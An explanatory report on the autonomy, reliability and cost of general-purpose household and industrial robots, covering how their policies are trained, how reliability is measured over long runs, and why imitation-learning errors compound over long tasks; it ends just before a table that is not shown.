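# Autonomy, reliability and cost of general-purpose robots in household and industrial work

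## What unsupervised robot work involves

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different tasks in places built for people. Some walk on two legs and others roll on wheels. According to McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?*, a robot is general-purpose if it can switch between tasks, whether or not it has a human shape. By late 2026 such robots could fold laundry, pack parcels and cook a sandwich. Unsupervised work is harder. It means working for hours or days with nobody steering the robot, watching it or waiting nearby to fix problems.

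Car plants already have robots that run dependably for years. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, describes an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on car frames thousands of times. An engineer has programmed its motion, the production line brings every frame to the same spot, and a fence keeps people out of reach. If a frame is missing, the arm will go through the same motion in empty air unless a separate sensor stops it. Much of its dependability therefore comes from the factory, which is arranged to prevent anything unexpected from happening near the arm.

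*π0.5* (2025), a report from the start-up Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot handling dirty dishes in a kitchen. The robot has to lift a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even when they lie in a pile and are unlike any in its training. Objects also differ in how they behave when gripped. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently to the same grip.

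Athletic feats are a poor guide to a robot's usefulness. In August 2026 a humanoid (a human-shaped robot) ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's record. But a running robot has to deal only with the floor, which doesn't move. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that "picking up a Coke can turns out to be very, very difficult".

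### How a robot learns a job

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In current general-purpose robots, the policy is usually a large neural network, and its training starts with teleoperation. A person steers the robot, from beside it or from a distance, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. For RT-2, the 2023 model whose approach the field followed, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers steer them through small jobs, such as opening a drawer and putting something in it, more than 130,000 times over 17 months. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes this work in detail.

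The next step is imitation learning, in which the network receives an image from one of the recordings and predicts what the operator did at that moment. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the operator's actual movement, and repeats this across all the recordings.

Google built RT-2 from a model that had already learned from text and pictures on the internet, then trained it further on the robot recordings so that it output movements much as a chatbot outputs words. Google called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA, meaning a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. In one test, the researchers put a can of cola on a counter beside photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot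 recordings.

Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. RT-2 received the instruction and one camera image and returned a short row of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, then the model received the same instruction with a new image and returned another row. Even a small job like moving the can might take dozens of rounds.

Newer VLAs output movement in short sequences called action chunks. Given "clean the bedroom", the π0.5 model first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then outputs 50 steps of joint movement that together last one second. One run of a large and rather slow network thus covers a second of motion.

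Developers divide the work differently. Google DeepMind (2026) offers a VLA for movement and a separate reasoning model that plans multi-step jobs. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses no VLA. Instead, GPT Astra, a general model that handles text and images, selects from a library of ready-made skills such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. With those skills, a Unitree G1 humanoid tidied a kitchen from which the researchers had collected no training data.

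Most real jobs still require fine-tuning, which means training a general model a little further on demonstrations of one task. For example, Physical Intelligence attempted a set of 15 challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025, most of which would be trivial for an eight-year-old. The company's staff collected 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Within four months they had shown a robot doing ten of the tasks. The robot succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost all of the tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person.

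The amount of teaching robots need is falling fast. Google's smallest VLA can be fitted to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, and in August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that can learn a new task from one human demonstration. Since October 2026 Physical Intelligence has run a trial service that lets other companies upload their own recordings, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. One demonstration may well be enough to convey what the job is, but measuring how often the robot gets it right takes many attempts.

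The need for fine-tuning also explains why, at present, robots with general-purpose bodies mostly do single-purpose jobs. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, for example, carries warehouse totes, as Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* notes. According to Understanding AI, companies choose work that varies too much for ordinary automation but not too much for the robot's policy to handle.

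### Dinner and the washing-up

Suppose someone will be out until six o'clock and wants a grilled cheese sandwich ready then and a clean kitchen afterwards. A person could easily do this.

The robot first has to find things. The bread is in a cupboard, the cheese is in the fridge behind something else, and the pan may be wherever the last person left it. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on fetching everything for a recipe in kitchens that were absent from the training data. This is a fair imitation of the problem, but the instructions made it much easier by giving each item's location, down to the drawer on the left of the sink. People don't normally write out such details before going to work. HomeBody went further by searching its own stored images to locate a medicine that was out of view.

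The steps also have to come in the right order and at the right time. Torne and colleagues counted a side of the sandwich as properly cooked if it spent between 30 seconds and three minutes in the pan. A robot washing a plate has to soap it before rinsing it, and has to wash both sides. Some steps leave no visible trace. Lee's example is a bowl of white powder, which looks much the same whether or not salt has been added, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot tell.

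An unsupervised robot also has to detect by itself when something goes wrong. Some fridges do not show which side the door opens from, and in Physical Intelligence's tests, robots that kept no record of their last attempt pulled at the hinge side again and again. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that VLAs typically have no explicit way to monitor whether a task is still on course. Late detection is a bigger problem in cooking, because a robot can refold a badly folded shirt but cannot fix a burnt sandwich. Rivière and Denain count this among the reasons why cooking lags behind laundry.

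The robot must not harm people or damage the house. Most legged humanoids have to balance actively, so one that loses power falls over and can land on people or objects. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from staff. 1X designed a light, yielding humanoid for homes, but still excluded families with young children from the trials it planned for late 2026. Wheels remove the danger of falling, but a wheeled robot can still cause harm at the stove. The simplest safety rule in robotics, to stop when in doubt, does not work for cooking, because stopping with the gas lit makes matters worse.

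An unsupervised robot also has to cope with changes from one day to the next. By tomorrow the family has eaten the cheese, moved the pan and left a school project on the counter, while the robot has had to recharge and its joints have worn a little more. The robots in the MEM tests could draw on a record of at most fifteen minutes, and Torne and colleagues leave memory that spans weeks or months to future work. In its own account of the same research, Physical Intelligence imagines a customer who asks for dinner at six and a clean house on Wednesdays, which the robot would have to keep track of for weeks.

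Progress on the cooking itself has been quick. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain placed simple meals in their lowest category, "early research stage", because robots had shown only fragments of the task. Their demanding criteria included learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. A month later Torne and colleagues reported robots that assembled, grilled, flipped and plated a cheese sandwich. On 5 December 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) described a video of a humanoid making a burger from start to finish and then tidying up, in one continuous take that the company had sped up fourfold.

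### Once, all day, and at what price

A video like that is evidence only of whether a robot can cook dinner once, and even that evidence needs care. A continuous take rules out cuts, but viewers can't tell how many takes came before it or whether someone off camera was steering the robot. Remote control is a practical concern. In August 2026, De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Present-Day Developments* on a San Francisco woman who had tried Tau's humanoid housekeeper at $30 an hour. She thought it did a solid job, but a human operator was controlling it remotely.

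A good demonstration is little evidence that a robot can do a task all day without help. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten can look good on video but is poorly suited to unsupervised work, because someone has to be available when it fails. Physical Intelligence (2026) published better evidence in February. A robot from the company Ultra, running a fine-tuned Physical Intelligence model, packed customers' orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model went wrong. If that figure is a share of running time, as it is for the laundry results in the same report, the robot needed about 17 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. That is a small amount of labour, but Ultra still has to keep someone on call, and the figure doesn't show how often the robot needed help.

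The remaining question is whether the robot does the work for less than a person would cost. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are three to ten times slower than people and argue that a twenty-hour working day compensates. This holds only near the fast end of that range. At a third of human speed, a robot does a little under seven hours of human work in twenty hours, which is nearly a shift, but at a tenth of human speed it does only two. Slowness matters less in a home, since the owner can be elsewhere while the robot works. According to Understanding AI, the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting a robot to work.

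The cost of using a robot depends partly on how much supervision it needs. A remotely steered cleaner takes an hour of someone's time for every hour of cleaning, and the customer or the company must also pay for the machine. If one person can supervise twenty robots, each hour of cleaning takes only about three minutes of labor. The welding arm meets every criterion for its one weld because its owners could spread the cost of programming and fencing over thousands of identical joints. A household has no task that repeats identically thousands of times, so it can't spread those costs in the same way.

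Many people in the field now think that individual skills are no longer the main difficulty for robots. Physical Intelligence wrote in March 2026 that the bottleneck was increasingly in how a robot uses its skills in complex tasks, rather than in the skills themselves. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *HELM* that vision-language-action models (VLAs) that do well on short tasks fail systematically on long ones. Engineers at the robotics company Sereact write in *Cortex 2.0* (2026) that industrial work requires reliable execution over long tasks, where VLAs are brittle because they only react to the present moment. A stronger claim is that the main obstacles to useful general-purpose robots are now getting them to work reliably for long periods without help and bringing their cost per task below that of human labour. Competing explanations are poor transfer to new objects and places,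 clumsy hands or a shortage of training data.

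## Measuring reliability over long runs

Whether unreliability is what holds robots back depends partly on how researchers measure reliability. Most papers report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. For each attempt, a person puts the objects in their starting places and starts the policy, which runs until the robot succeeds or runs out of time. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of test, notes that even benchmarks with carefully fixed starting conditions usually need a person to recreate those conditions before every attempt.

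During a working day, nobody resets the scene before each attempt, so small changes can add up. A robot packing boxes might nudge its stack of flat cardboard a few millimetres each time, and after an hour the stack may be in a position that never occurred in the policy's training. Roboticists call such a difference between training and use distribution shift, and here the robot's own work causes it. Engineers at Tommoro Robotics report in *Habilis-β* (2026) that models with a high single-attempt success rate got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task. Tests that reset the scene before every attempt do not detect this problem.

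A success rate also leaves out how long a task takes and how serious each failure is. One robot might fold nine shirts out of ten in a minute each, drop the tenth on the table and carry on. Another might take ten minutes per shirt, jam its gripper in the basket on the tenth and wait for help. Both have a success rate of 90%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, distinguishes what a policy can do from how dependably it does it as conditions vary and its own errors accumulate.

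### From failures to working time

Factory engineers have long used other measures, and they suit robots well. Tasks per hour is the number of successfully completed tasks divided by the hours of running time. Mean time between interventions, or MTBI, is running time divided by the number of interventions. An intervention is any event in which a person must help, reset or stop the robot before work can go on. Mean time to repair is the average time from the stoppage until the robot is working again, including the wait for someone to turn up. Availability is the share of time in which the robot is able to work:

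availability = MTBI / (MTBI + mean time to repair)

A robot that runs for an average of 100 minutes before it needs human help has an availability of 100/101, or 99%, in a warehouse where a remote operator frees it within a minute. In a house whose owner is out from 9:00 to 18:00, the same robot gets stuck at about 10:40 on an average day and stays stuck until the owner returns, so it works for roughly 100 of the 540 minutes.

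Availability isn't enough on its own either. A robot that stops every ten hours and takes an hour to repair is available 91% of the time, as is one that stops every ten minutes and takes a minute to free. The first needs a technician about twice a day, while the second needs someone to free it more than five times an hour.

Small differences in success rate turn into large differences in MTBI. Suppose a robot does a job with a 60-second cycle, such as loading a part into a machine, and needs a person's help after every failure. At 99% success it fails once in 100 cycles on average, so it needs help every 100 minutes, or about five times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9% it needs help every 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. At 99.99% the interval is 10,000 minutes, or about a week of continuous running.

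These are averages. If failures occur at random, the 99% robot has less than a 1% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without help. The chance is 62% for the 99.9% robot and 95% for the 99.99% robot.

The time between calls for help also depends on the length of the cycle. At 99% success, a robot that sorts a package every three seconds needs help every five minutes, while one that spends ten minutes on each shirt goes nearly 17 hours. The ability to recover from failures matters too. If the robot in the 60-second example could fix nine out of ten failures by itself, it would go as long between calls at 99% success as a robot that never recovers does at 99.9%.

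MTBI counts interruptions, but an employer also pays for their length. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) stops the robot's clock while a person is helping and adds up the person's time separately. It compared two rules for running a robot that practises a task without resets. The success rates were 79% and 66%, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Human time per success was 2.3 seconds under one rule and 10.4 under the other. Most of that time had causes other than the rule, so the comparison is weak evidence about which rule is better. But success rates alone would have left out the human effort.

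### How much testing a claim needs

A robot that is far from perfect will sometimes succeed in ten out of ten attempts. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports ten trials of each of its methods on each task and lists the 95% confidence intervals for samples of that size. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and nine with a rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

A robot with a true failure rate of p completes n attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. For small p, that bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the robot fails less than 1% of the time. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 50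 hours at one attempt per minute.

| Success rate to show | MTBI at a 60-second cycle | Clean cycles needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 300 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | about 17 hours | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 99.99% | about a week | 30,000 | about three weeks |

A single failure during the test raises the number of cycles needed to demonstrate 99.9% reliability from 3,000 to about 4,700, and a second raises it to about 6,300. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cycles without a failure. A company that wants to pass on the first try therefore needs a robot much more reliable than it claims. At a true rate of 99.99%, the chance is 74%. Ten robots can complete the 50 hours of testing in five hours, but that is too short to show whether a robot gets worse over a full shift. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever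 the company updates the policy.

Published studies of robot policies usually run too few trials to measure reliability precisely. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 well-known papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None gave confidence intervals. By Arkhangelskiy's calculation, estimating one success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the number at about 100 for a margin of ten points. The same survey gives an example in which two policies are tried 20 times each and their success rates differ by 18 points. The chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually the better one is still more than one in ten.

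Arkhangelskiy, who works at Positronic Robotics, also ran a more careful comparison. Four publicly available policies used the same arm to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the operator did not know which policy was running. With about 35 runs per policy and object, the top two policies were indistinguishable. Four reasonable ways of summarising the same recordings produced three different winners. A person steering the same arm was about seven times faster than the best policy.

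More attempts don't help much if they are all alike. The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but 3,000 cycles at one bench over one weekend share the same lighting, the same camera position and much the same parts. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one policy's completion rate differed by 22 points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side.

The best test record from 2025 shows both the strength of the rule and this weakness. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks. In the longest series, the system folded 250 towels out of 250, which puts the failure rate on that task below about 1.2%. Most of the other results rest on 50 trials each, and 50 successes out of 50 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. On towels of a shape it had not trained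 on, the system succeeded 80% of the time.

Lei and colleagues also put a juicing robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without a failure. The 3/n rule can be applied to time as well. If nothing goes wrong in T hours, the MTBI is probably at least T/3. The mall run therefore supports an MTBI of at least about two hours and twenty minutes. The true figure may be much longer, but a seven-hour run is too short to establish that.

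### One hour at a conveyor

Tommoro Robotics evaluated Habilis-β, a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot's own computer, by having the robot repeat one task for an hour. Staff reset the scene only when the robot could not continue. An intervention counted as a timeout if the robot failed to finish a cycle within a time limit and the operator reset it, or as an abort if the operator had to end the attempt, for example with the emergency stop. A robot that picked up the wrong number of objects was allowed to correct itself before time ran out.

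For the real-world test, the company used the RB-Y1, a two-armed humanoid with simple two-finger grippers. The robot had to pick one object with each hand from two bins holding more than 100 jumbled objects, drop both into an open box as it passed on a conveyor, then repeat. Staff shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had just failed three times. These rules keep the task from getting steadily harder, but they also make the hour-long test somewhat easier than a real shift.

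The engineers plot each policy on a "productivity-reliability plane", with tasks per hour on the horizontal axis and MTBI on the vertical, so better policies lie further up and to the right. The plot is useful because a faster policy can have a lower MTBI. In simulation, the engineers sped up the parts of the training demonstrations in which the robot was only moving through free space. Output rose from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks per hour, while MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, but the robot made more attempts per hour and so had more failures per hour.

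Much of the paper is about training data. A standard demonstration begins with a tidy scene and ends at the moment of success, so a policy trained on such recordings gets no examples of what comes next. Tommoro instead recorded "cyclic" data, in which an operator steers the robot through the same task repeatedly without a break, so each recording includes the move from one cycle to the next and the disorder that builds up. The company collected about ten hours of this data for the conveyor task. Before training the model on cyclic data, it trained it on "play" data, recordings of people steering a robot with no set goal, which contain plenty of regrasping and small corrections.

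The engineers gave the same data to two competing models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and also trained both in the ordinary way. These are the results of the real-world hour:

| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | standard | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | standard | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |
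| GR00T N1.5 | play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | play and cyclic, sped up | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

The headline comparison, 124 tasks per hour against 19 for π0.5, reflects differences in both the model and the training data. Changing only the recordings raised π0.5 from 19 to 79 tasks per hour, which closes more than half of the gap. The engineers added play and cyclic recordings together, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the cyclic ones. Still, two unrelated models improved a great deal when their training resembled continuous work, which is decent evidence that the standard way of recording demonstrations is part of the problem.

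An MTBI of 137.4 seconds means about 26 interventions an hour, or some 210 in an eight-hour shift. If each took 30 seconds to clear, every hour of running would need 13 minutes of human help, and availability would be 82%. The helper could hardly leave the conveyor between calls. The MTBI is also uncertain because it is based on only 26 events. If failures occur at random, the true average could be anywhere from about one and a half to three and a half minutes.

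The numbers in the table are also less independent than they look. At a success rate of 82.7%, 124 completed tasks imply 150 attempts and 26 failures, which matches the 26 interventions. Every failed attempt counted as an intervention, so the MTBI in this test can be calculated from the success rate and the time per attempt. MTBI also depends on the time limit. In the simulated tests, the limit was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 for the third, so a robot that never succeeded would have had an average MTBI of 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5 with standard training scored 20.4 seconds with a success rate of 0.5%. Arkhangelskiy found a similar effect in his own data, where a longer time limit raised the mean time between failures and lowered the units handled per hour. MTBI figures from tests with different time limits are therefore hard to compare.

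### Longer runs

The most fully documented long run of 2026 involved a more specialized machine. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed station on a live production line for electric motors. The station picks up a motor, threads three soft cables into holes with less than a millimetre of clearance, and solders them. Most of its program is conventional, with small learned policies for the steps that vary. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, it finished 108 motors and made 324 cable connections, two of which failed. A worker took about 47 seconds to fix each failure.

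That gives an MTBI of about 155 minutes and an availability of 99.5%, if only failures count as interventions. But a worker also came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away finished motors, so the station never ran alone for longer than that. The visits also slowed the station, because the arms pause or slow when somebody comes close. At its nominal cycle of 159 seconds, the station would make 22 to 23 motors an hour, but it made about 21.

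The robot's software wrongly classified both cables as in place, and a worker found the failures during routine inspection. A robot that doesn't detect a failure won't signal for help, so without an inspector its MTBI would have looked perfect. Kim and colleagues give a success rate of 99.4% per connection, but each motor has three connections. If the two failures were on different motors, 98.1% of motors were connected correctly on the first attempt. With two failures in 324 connections, the true rate per connection could lie between about 97.8% and 99.8%.

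Longer unbroken series come from companies. In April 2026 Generalist reported that its GEN-1 model had packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention, folded more than 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.17% for the blocks and 3.5% for the shirts, assuming the company fixed the length of each series in advance. A streak picked out of a longer record is weaker evidence, because a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, Generalist's average, will complete 200 in a row in about one try out of seven. It would practically never reach 1,800, so the block-packing robot must be considerably better than 99%. The series also cover little time. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so 200 boxes take about 40 minutes.

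The number of hours a robot runs does not show how often people had to intervene. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes this point about a Physical Intelligence robot that made espresso for 13 hours, and recommends that anyone using robots commercially report uptime and interventions per operating hour. When six humanoids made by the Chinese company Agibot staffed a Shanghai shop for 24 hours in November 2026, the report of the event did not specify whether people had helped them, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). In May of that year, the robot maker Figure livestreamed humanoids sorting packages for more than 24 hours, which its chief executive described as free of failures. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* notes that several robots handed the work over to one another. When robots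 take turns, one can stop for repair while another keeps sorting, so each robot's MTBI could be much shorter than a day.

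## Why small errors accumulate in long tasks

Most long runs so far repeat one short cycle, so a failure affects only one parcel or shirt. A household job chains different steps together, and a failure in any of them can make the whole job fail. If a job has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot completes a 20-step job about 82% of the time and a 100-step job about 37% of the time. Making a sandwich and cleaning up afterwards could well take 100 steps, counting each grasp, wipe and cupboard door as one.

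| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The steps of a real task aren't independent, partly because failures share causes. Suppose a robot's kitchen is bright on half of all days, and each step never fails on bright days but fails 2% of the time on gloomy ones. The average success rate is still 99% per step, but the robot finishes a 100-step job 57% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated on gloomy days. It also helps if the robot can retry a step, for example by picking up a sock it has dropped.

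Other kinds of dependence between steps make failure more likely. A robot that puts a pan down with its handle against the wall has completed that step but made the next grasp harder. Researchers will miss this effect if they test each step separately, from a tidy start, and then multiply the success rates. Agia instead estimates the probability that a whole sequence of behaviours will succeed and chooses the most promising sequence.

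### Drifting away from the demonstrations

The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the job, but p often falls for a policy that learned by imitation. If the policy moves the gripper three millimetres to the left of where the operator would have moved it, the next camera image differs slightly from every image in the recordings. The network's next output is then a little less accurate, and the gripper ends up further off. Skilled operators add to the problem because their recordings contain few awkward positions, and so few examples of getting out of one. This is distribution shift, as with the stack of cardboard, but here it can build up within seconds.

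Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a policy is trained to imitate an expert, the harm from its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

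Until the policy makes its first mistake, it is in situations that the expert would also have met, so the error rate ε applies. The probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is εT. After a mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at each of the T steps. The extra cost is therefore at most εT × T.

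If the policy makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 1 over 100 steps, 100 over 1,000 steps and 10,000 over 10,000 steps. The last figure means that every step may go wrong. The π0.5 model runs at 50 steps a second, so it completes 10,000 steps in three minutes and twenty seconds.

This is an upper bound, and many jobs will stay far below it. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach it. Because ε is an average over all T steps, the whole risk of error could fall on the first step, which would then go wrong with probability εT. If the policy can never recover from that mistake, it harms every later step too. If each mistake harmed only its own step, the bound would be just εT, so the additional factor of T comes from the inability to recover.

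### Collecting corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Like ordinary imitation learning, it starts by training a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations. The policy then takes control while a computer records the situations it reaches, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each. DAgger adds these answers to the original data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, since a poor policy would otherwise spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

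The training data now cover the situations that the policy reaches, and the extra cost falls from as much as εT² to about uεT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is low for knocking a sleeve askew while folding a shirt, because the expert straightens it in a few steps, and high for dropping a glass. In the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

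The ε in this guarantee is the error rate in the messy situations the policy itself gets into, which may be higher than its error rate on clean demonstrations. The number of training rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to uT. Ross and colleagues ran their control tests in a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes break nothing. With a real robot, a person has to be present for every round. The cyclic recordings from the conveyor test are an easier way to capture disorder, although the operator, not the policy, creates that disorder.

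### Small errors in continuous movements

Counting mistakes works for a video game with a few buttons, but a robot's joint can move to any angle, and a network will almost never output exactly the angle the operator chose. If only exact matches count as correct, every step is a mistake, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Rounding each movement to one of a fixed set of values would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also compound.

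Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured error as the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. They proved that the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data. In the problems they constructed, the error after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the training error, until it reaches a cap. 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200 steps, which is four seconds of movement at π0.5's rate.

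Those problems look easy. The system is smooth and stable, meaning that the effect of any small push dies away exponentially, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. The expert is also smooth and never acts at random. But the learner has only the demonstrations. It can't try the system out and doesn't know how the system responds to commands. Its policy must also be "simple", meaning that the output changes smoothly, depends only on the current state, and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state.

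The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings and differ only in a direction in which the expert never strays. In a simplified version, pushing left corrects a deviation in one system and enlarges it in the other. The learner can't tell which system it has, so any correction it learns will make errors grow in one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random commands did better than every trained policy. They also found that the error in use rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell, so an engineer who checked only the demonstration error would have missed the problem.

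If the system may be unstable on its own, the worst-case factor becomes 2^T, and no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids it. These theorems establish that such problems exist, but not that folding a shirt is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and that policies that aren't "simple" can escape the 1.05^T construction.

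One way to spread the demonstrations is to add small random disturbances to the expert's commands during recording, so that the data include recoveries. According to Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, this prevents exponential error growth without further rounds of expert corrections. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as more elaborate methods that need those corrections.

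### When length need not matter

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained policies with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily when it gives a lower probability to the expert's action. Added up over a recording, this loss reflects the probability that the policy would have produced the whole recording. A low loss therefore limits the chance of straying anywhere in the run, so the analysis does not need to multiply a per-step error by the number of steps.

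For an expert who doesn't act at random, the shortfall is at most proportional to R × log|Π| / n, where R is the most the whole job can be worth, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. T doesn't appear in this bound, but the bound stays the same for longer jobs only if the value of the whole job is also fixed, as it is for a dinner that is either ready or not. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T². The learner must also use one set of parameters for all time steps, because a separate policy for each step adds another factor of T. Finally, the expert's own policy must be among those the learner can choose.

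Foster and colleagues also showed that DAgger-style corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. In their simulations of a walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the policy and the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the runs got longer.

The two theories don't contradict each other. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires the learner to match the expert's actions almost exactly, which is impossible for a non-random expert with continuous actions. The guarantee therefore applies more naturally to choosing the next job from a list than to steering a wrist. However, the simulated walker has continuous actions and its error didn't grow with task length, so exponential growth is not universal. The guarantee also requires the expert to be among the candidate policies. This is harder to meet in robotics, because a human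 operator remembers what happened ten seconds ago and most robot policies have no memory of it.

### Committing to a short sequence

Nearly all current robot policies use action chunking, which means they output a short sequence of actions at a time. In π0.5, each sequence lasts one second. The robot carries out some or all of a sequence before using a new camera image. This keeps the robot following one plan, and it makes fewer decisions based on a slightly wrong position. However, it also reacts more slowly. If a glass starts to slip just after a one-second chunk begins, the robot may not respond until the chunk ends.

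Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough action chunks prevent exponential growth of errors when the system is stable without feedback from the policy. They argue that many robot arms roughly meet this condition, because the policy outputs only a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. One wrong target puts the arm a few millimetres off, and the correct targets that follow bring it back.

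That argument applies better to the arm than to the objects it touches. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters in mid-air, but it can jam a peg at the edge of a hole. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption on twelve simulated tasks. At many points in each task, Goyal added an error about as large as the policy usually makes to one movement, replayed the rest of the sequence and measured whether the gap from the undisturbed run grew or shrank. A second version of the test let the policy replan at every step.

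At most points the change in error was too small or too noisy to classify. At the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and replanning seldom changed which of the two happened. In the human demonstrations, the median error grew by about 0.9% per step when the robot was moving a can and 1.7% when it was fitting a square nut. Over 24 steps, those rates enlarge an error by about 24% and 50%. Both are well below the 5% per step in Simchowitz's construction. Goyal found that most of the growth comes in the first few steps, so extrapolating these rates over a whole job would be wrong. But the results suggest that neither the arm nor the policy reliably removes an error once it occurs.

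If the stability argument holds only in places, chunking must help for other reasons too. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. In the paper's worst-case analysis, errors can grow as 2^T over T steps for a policy that uses the current image. With chunks of k steps, the bound is (k + 1)^(T/k), which for k = 10 means growth of about 27% per step instead of 100%. The delayed policy has the same bound, because an older image comes from a time when less error had built up and so looks more like the training data.

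The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in simulation. "Random delay" means that the policy picks a different delay at each step.

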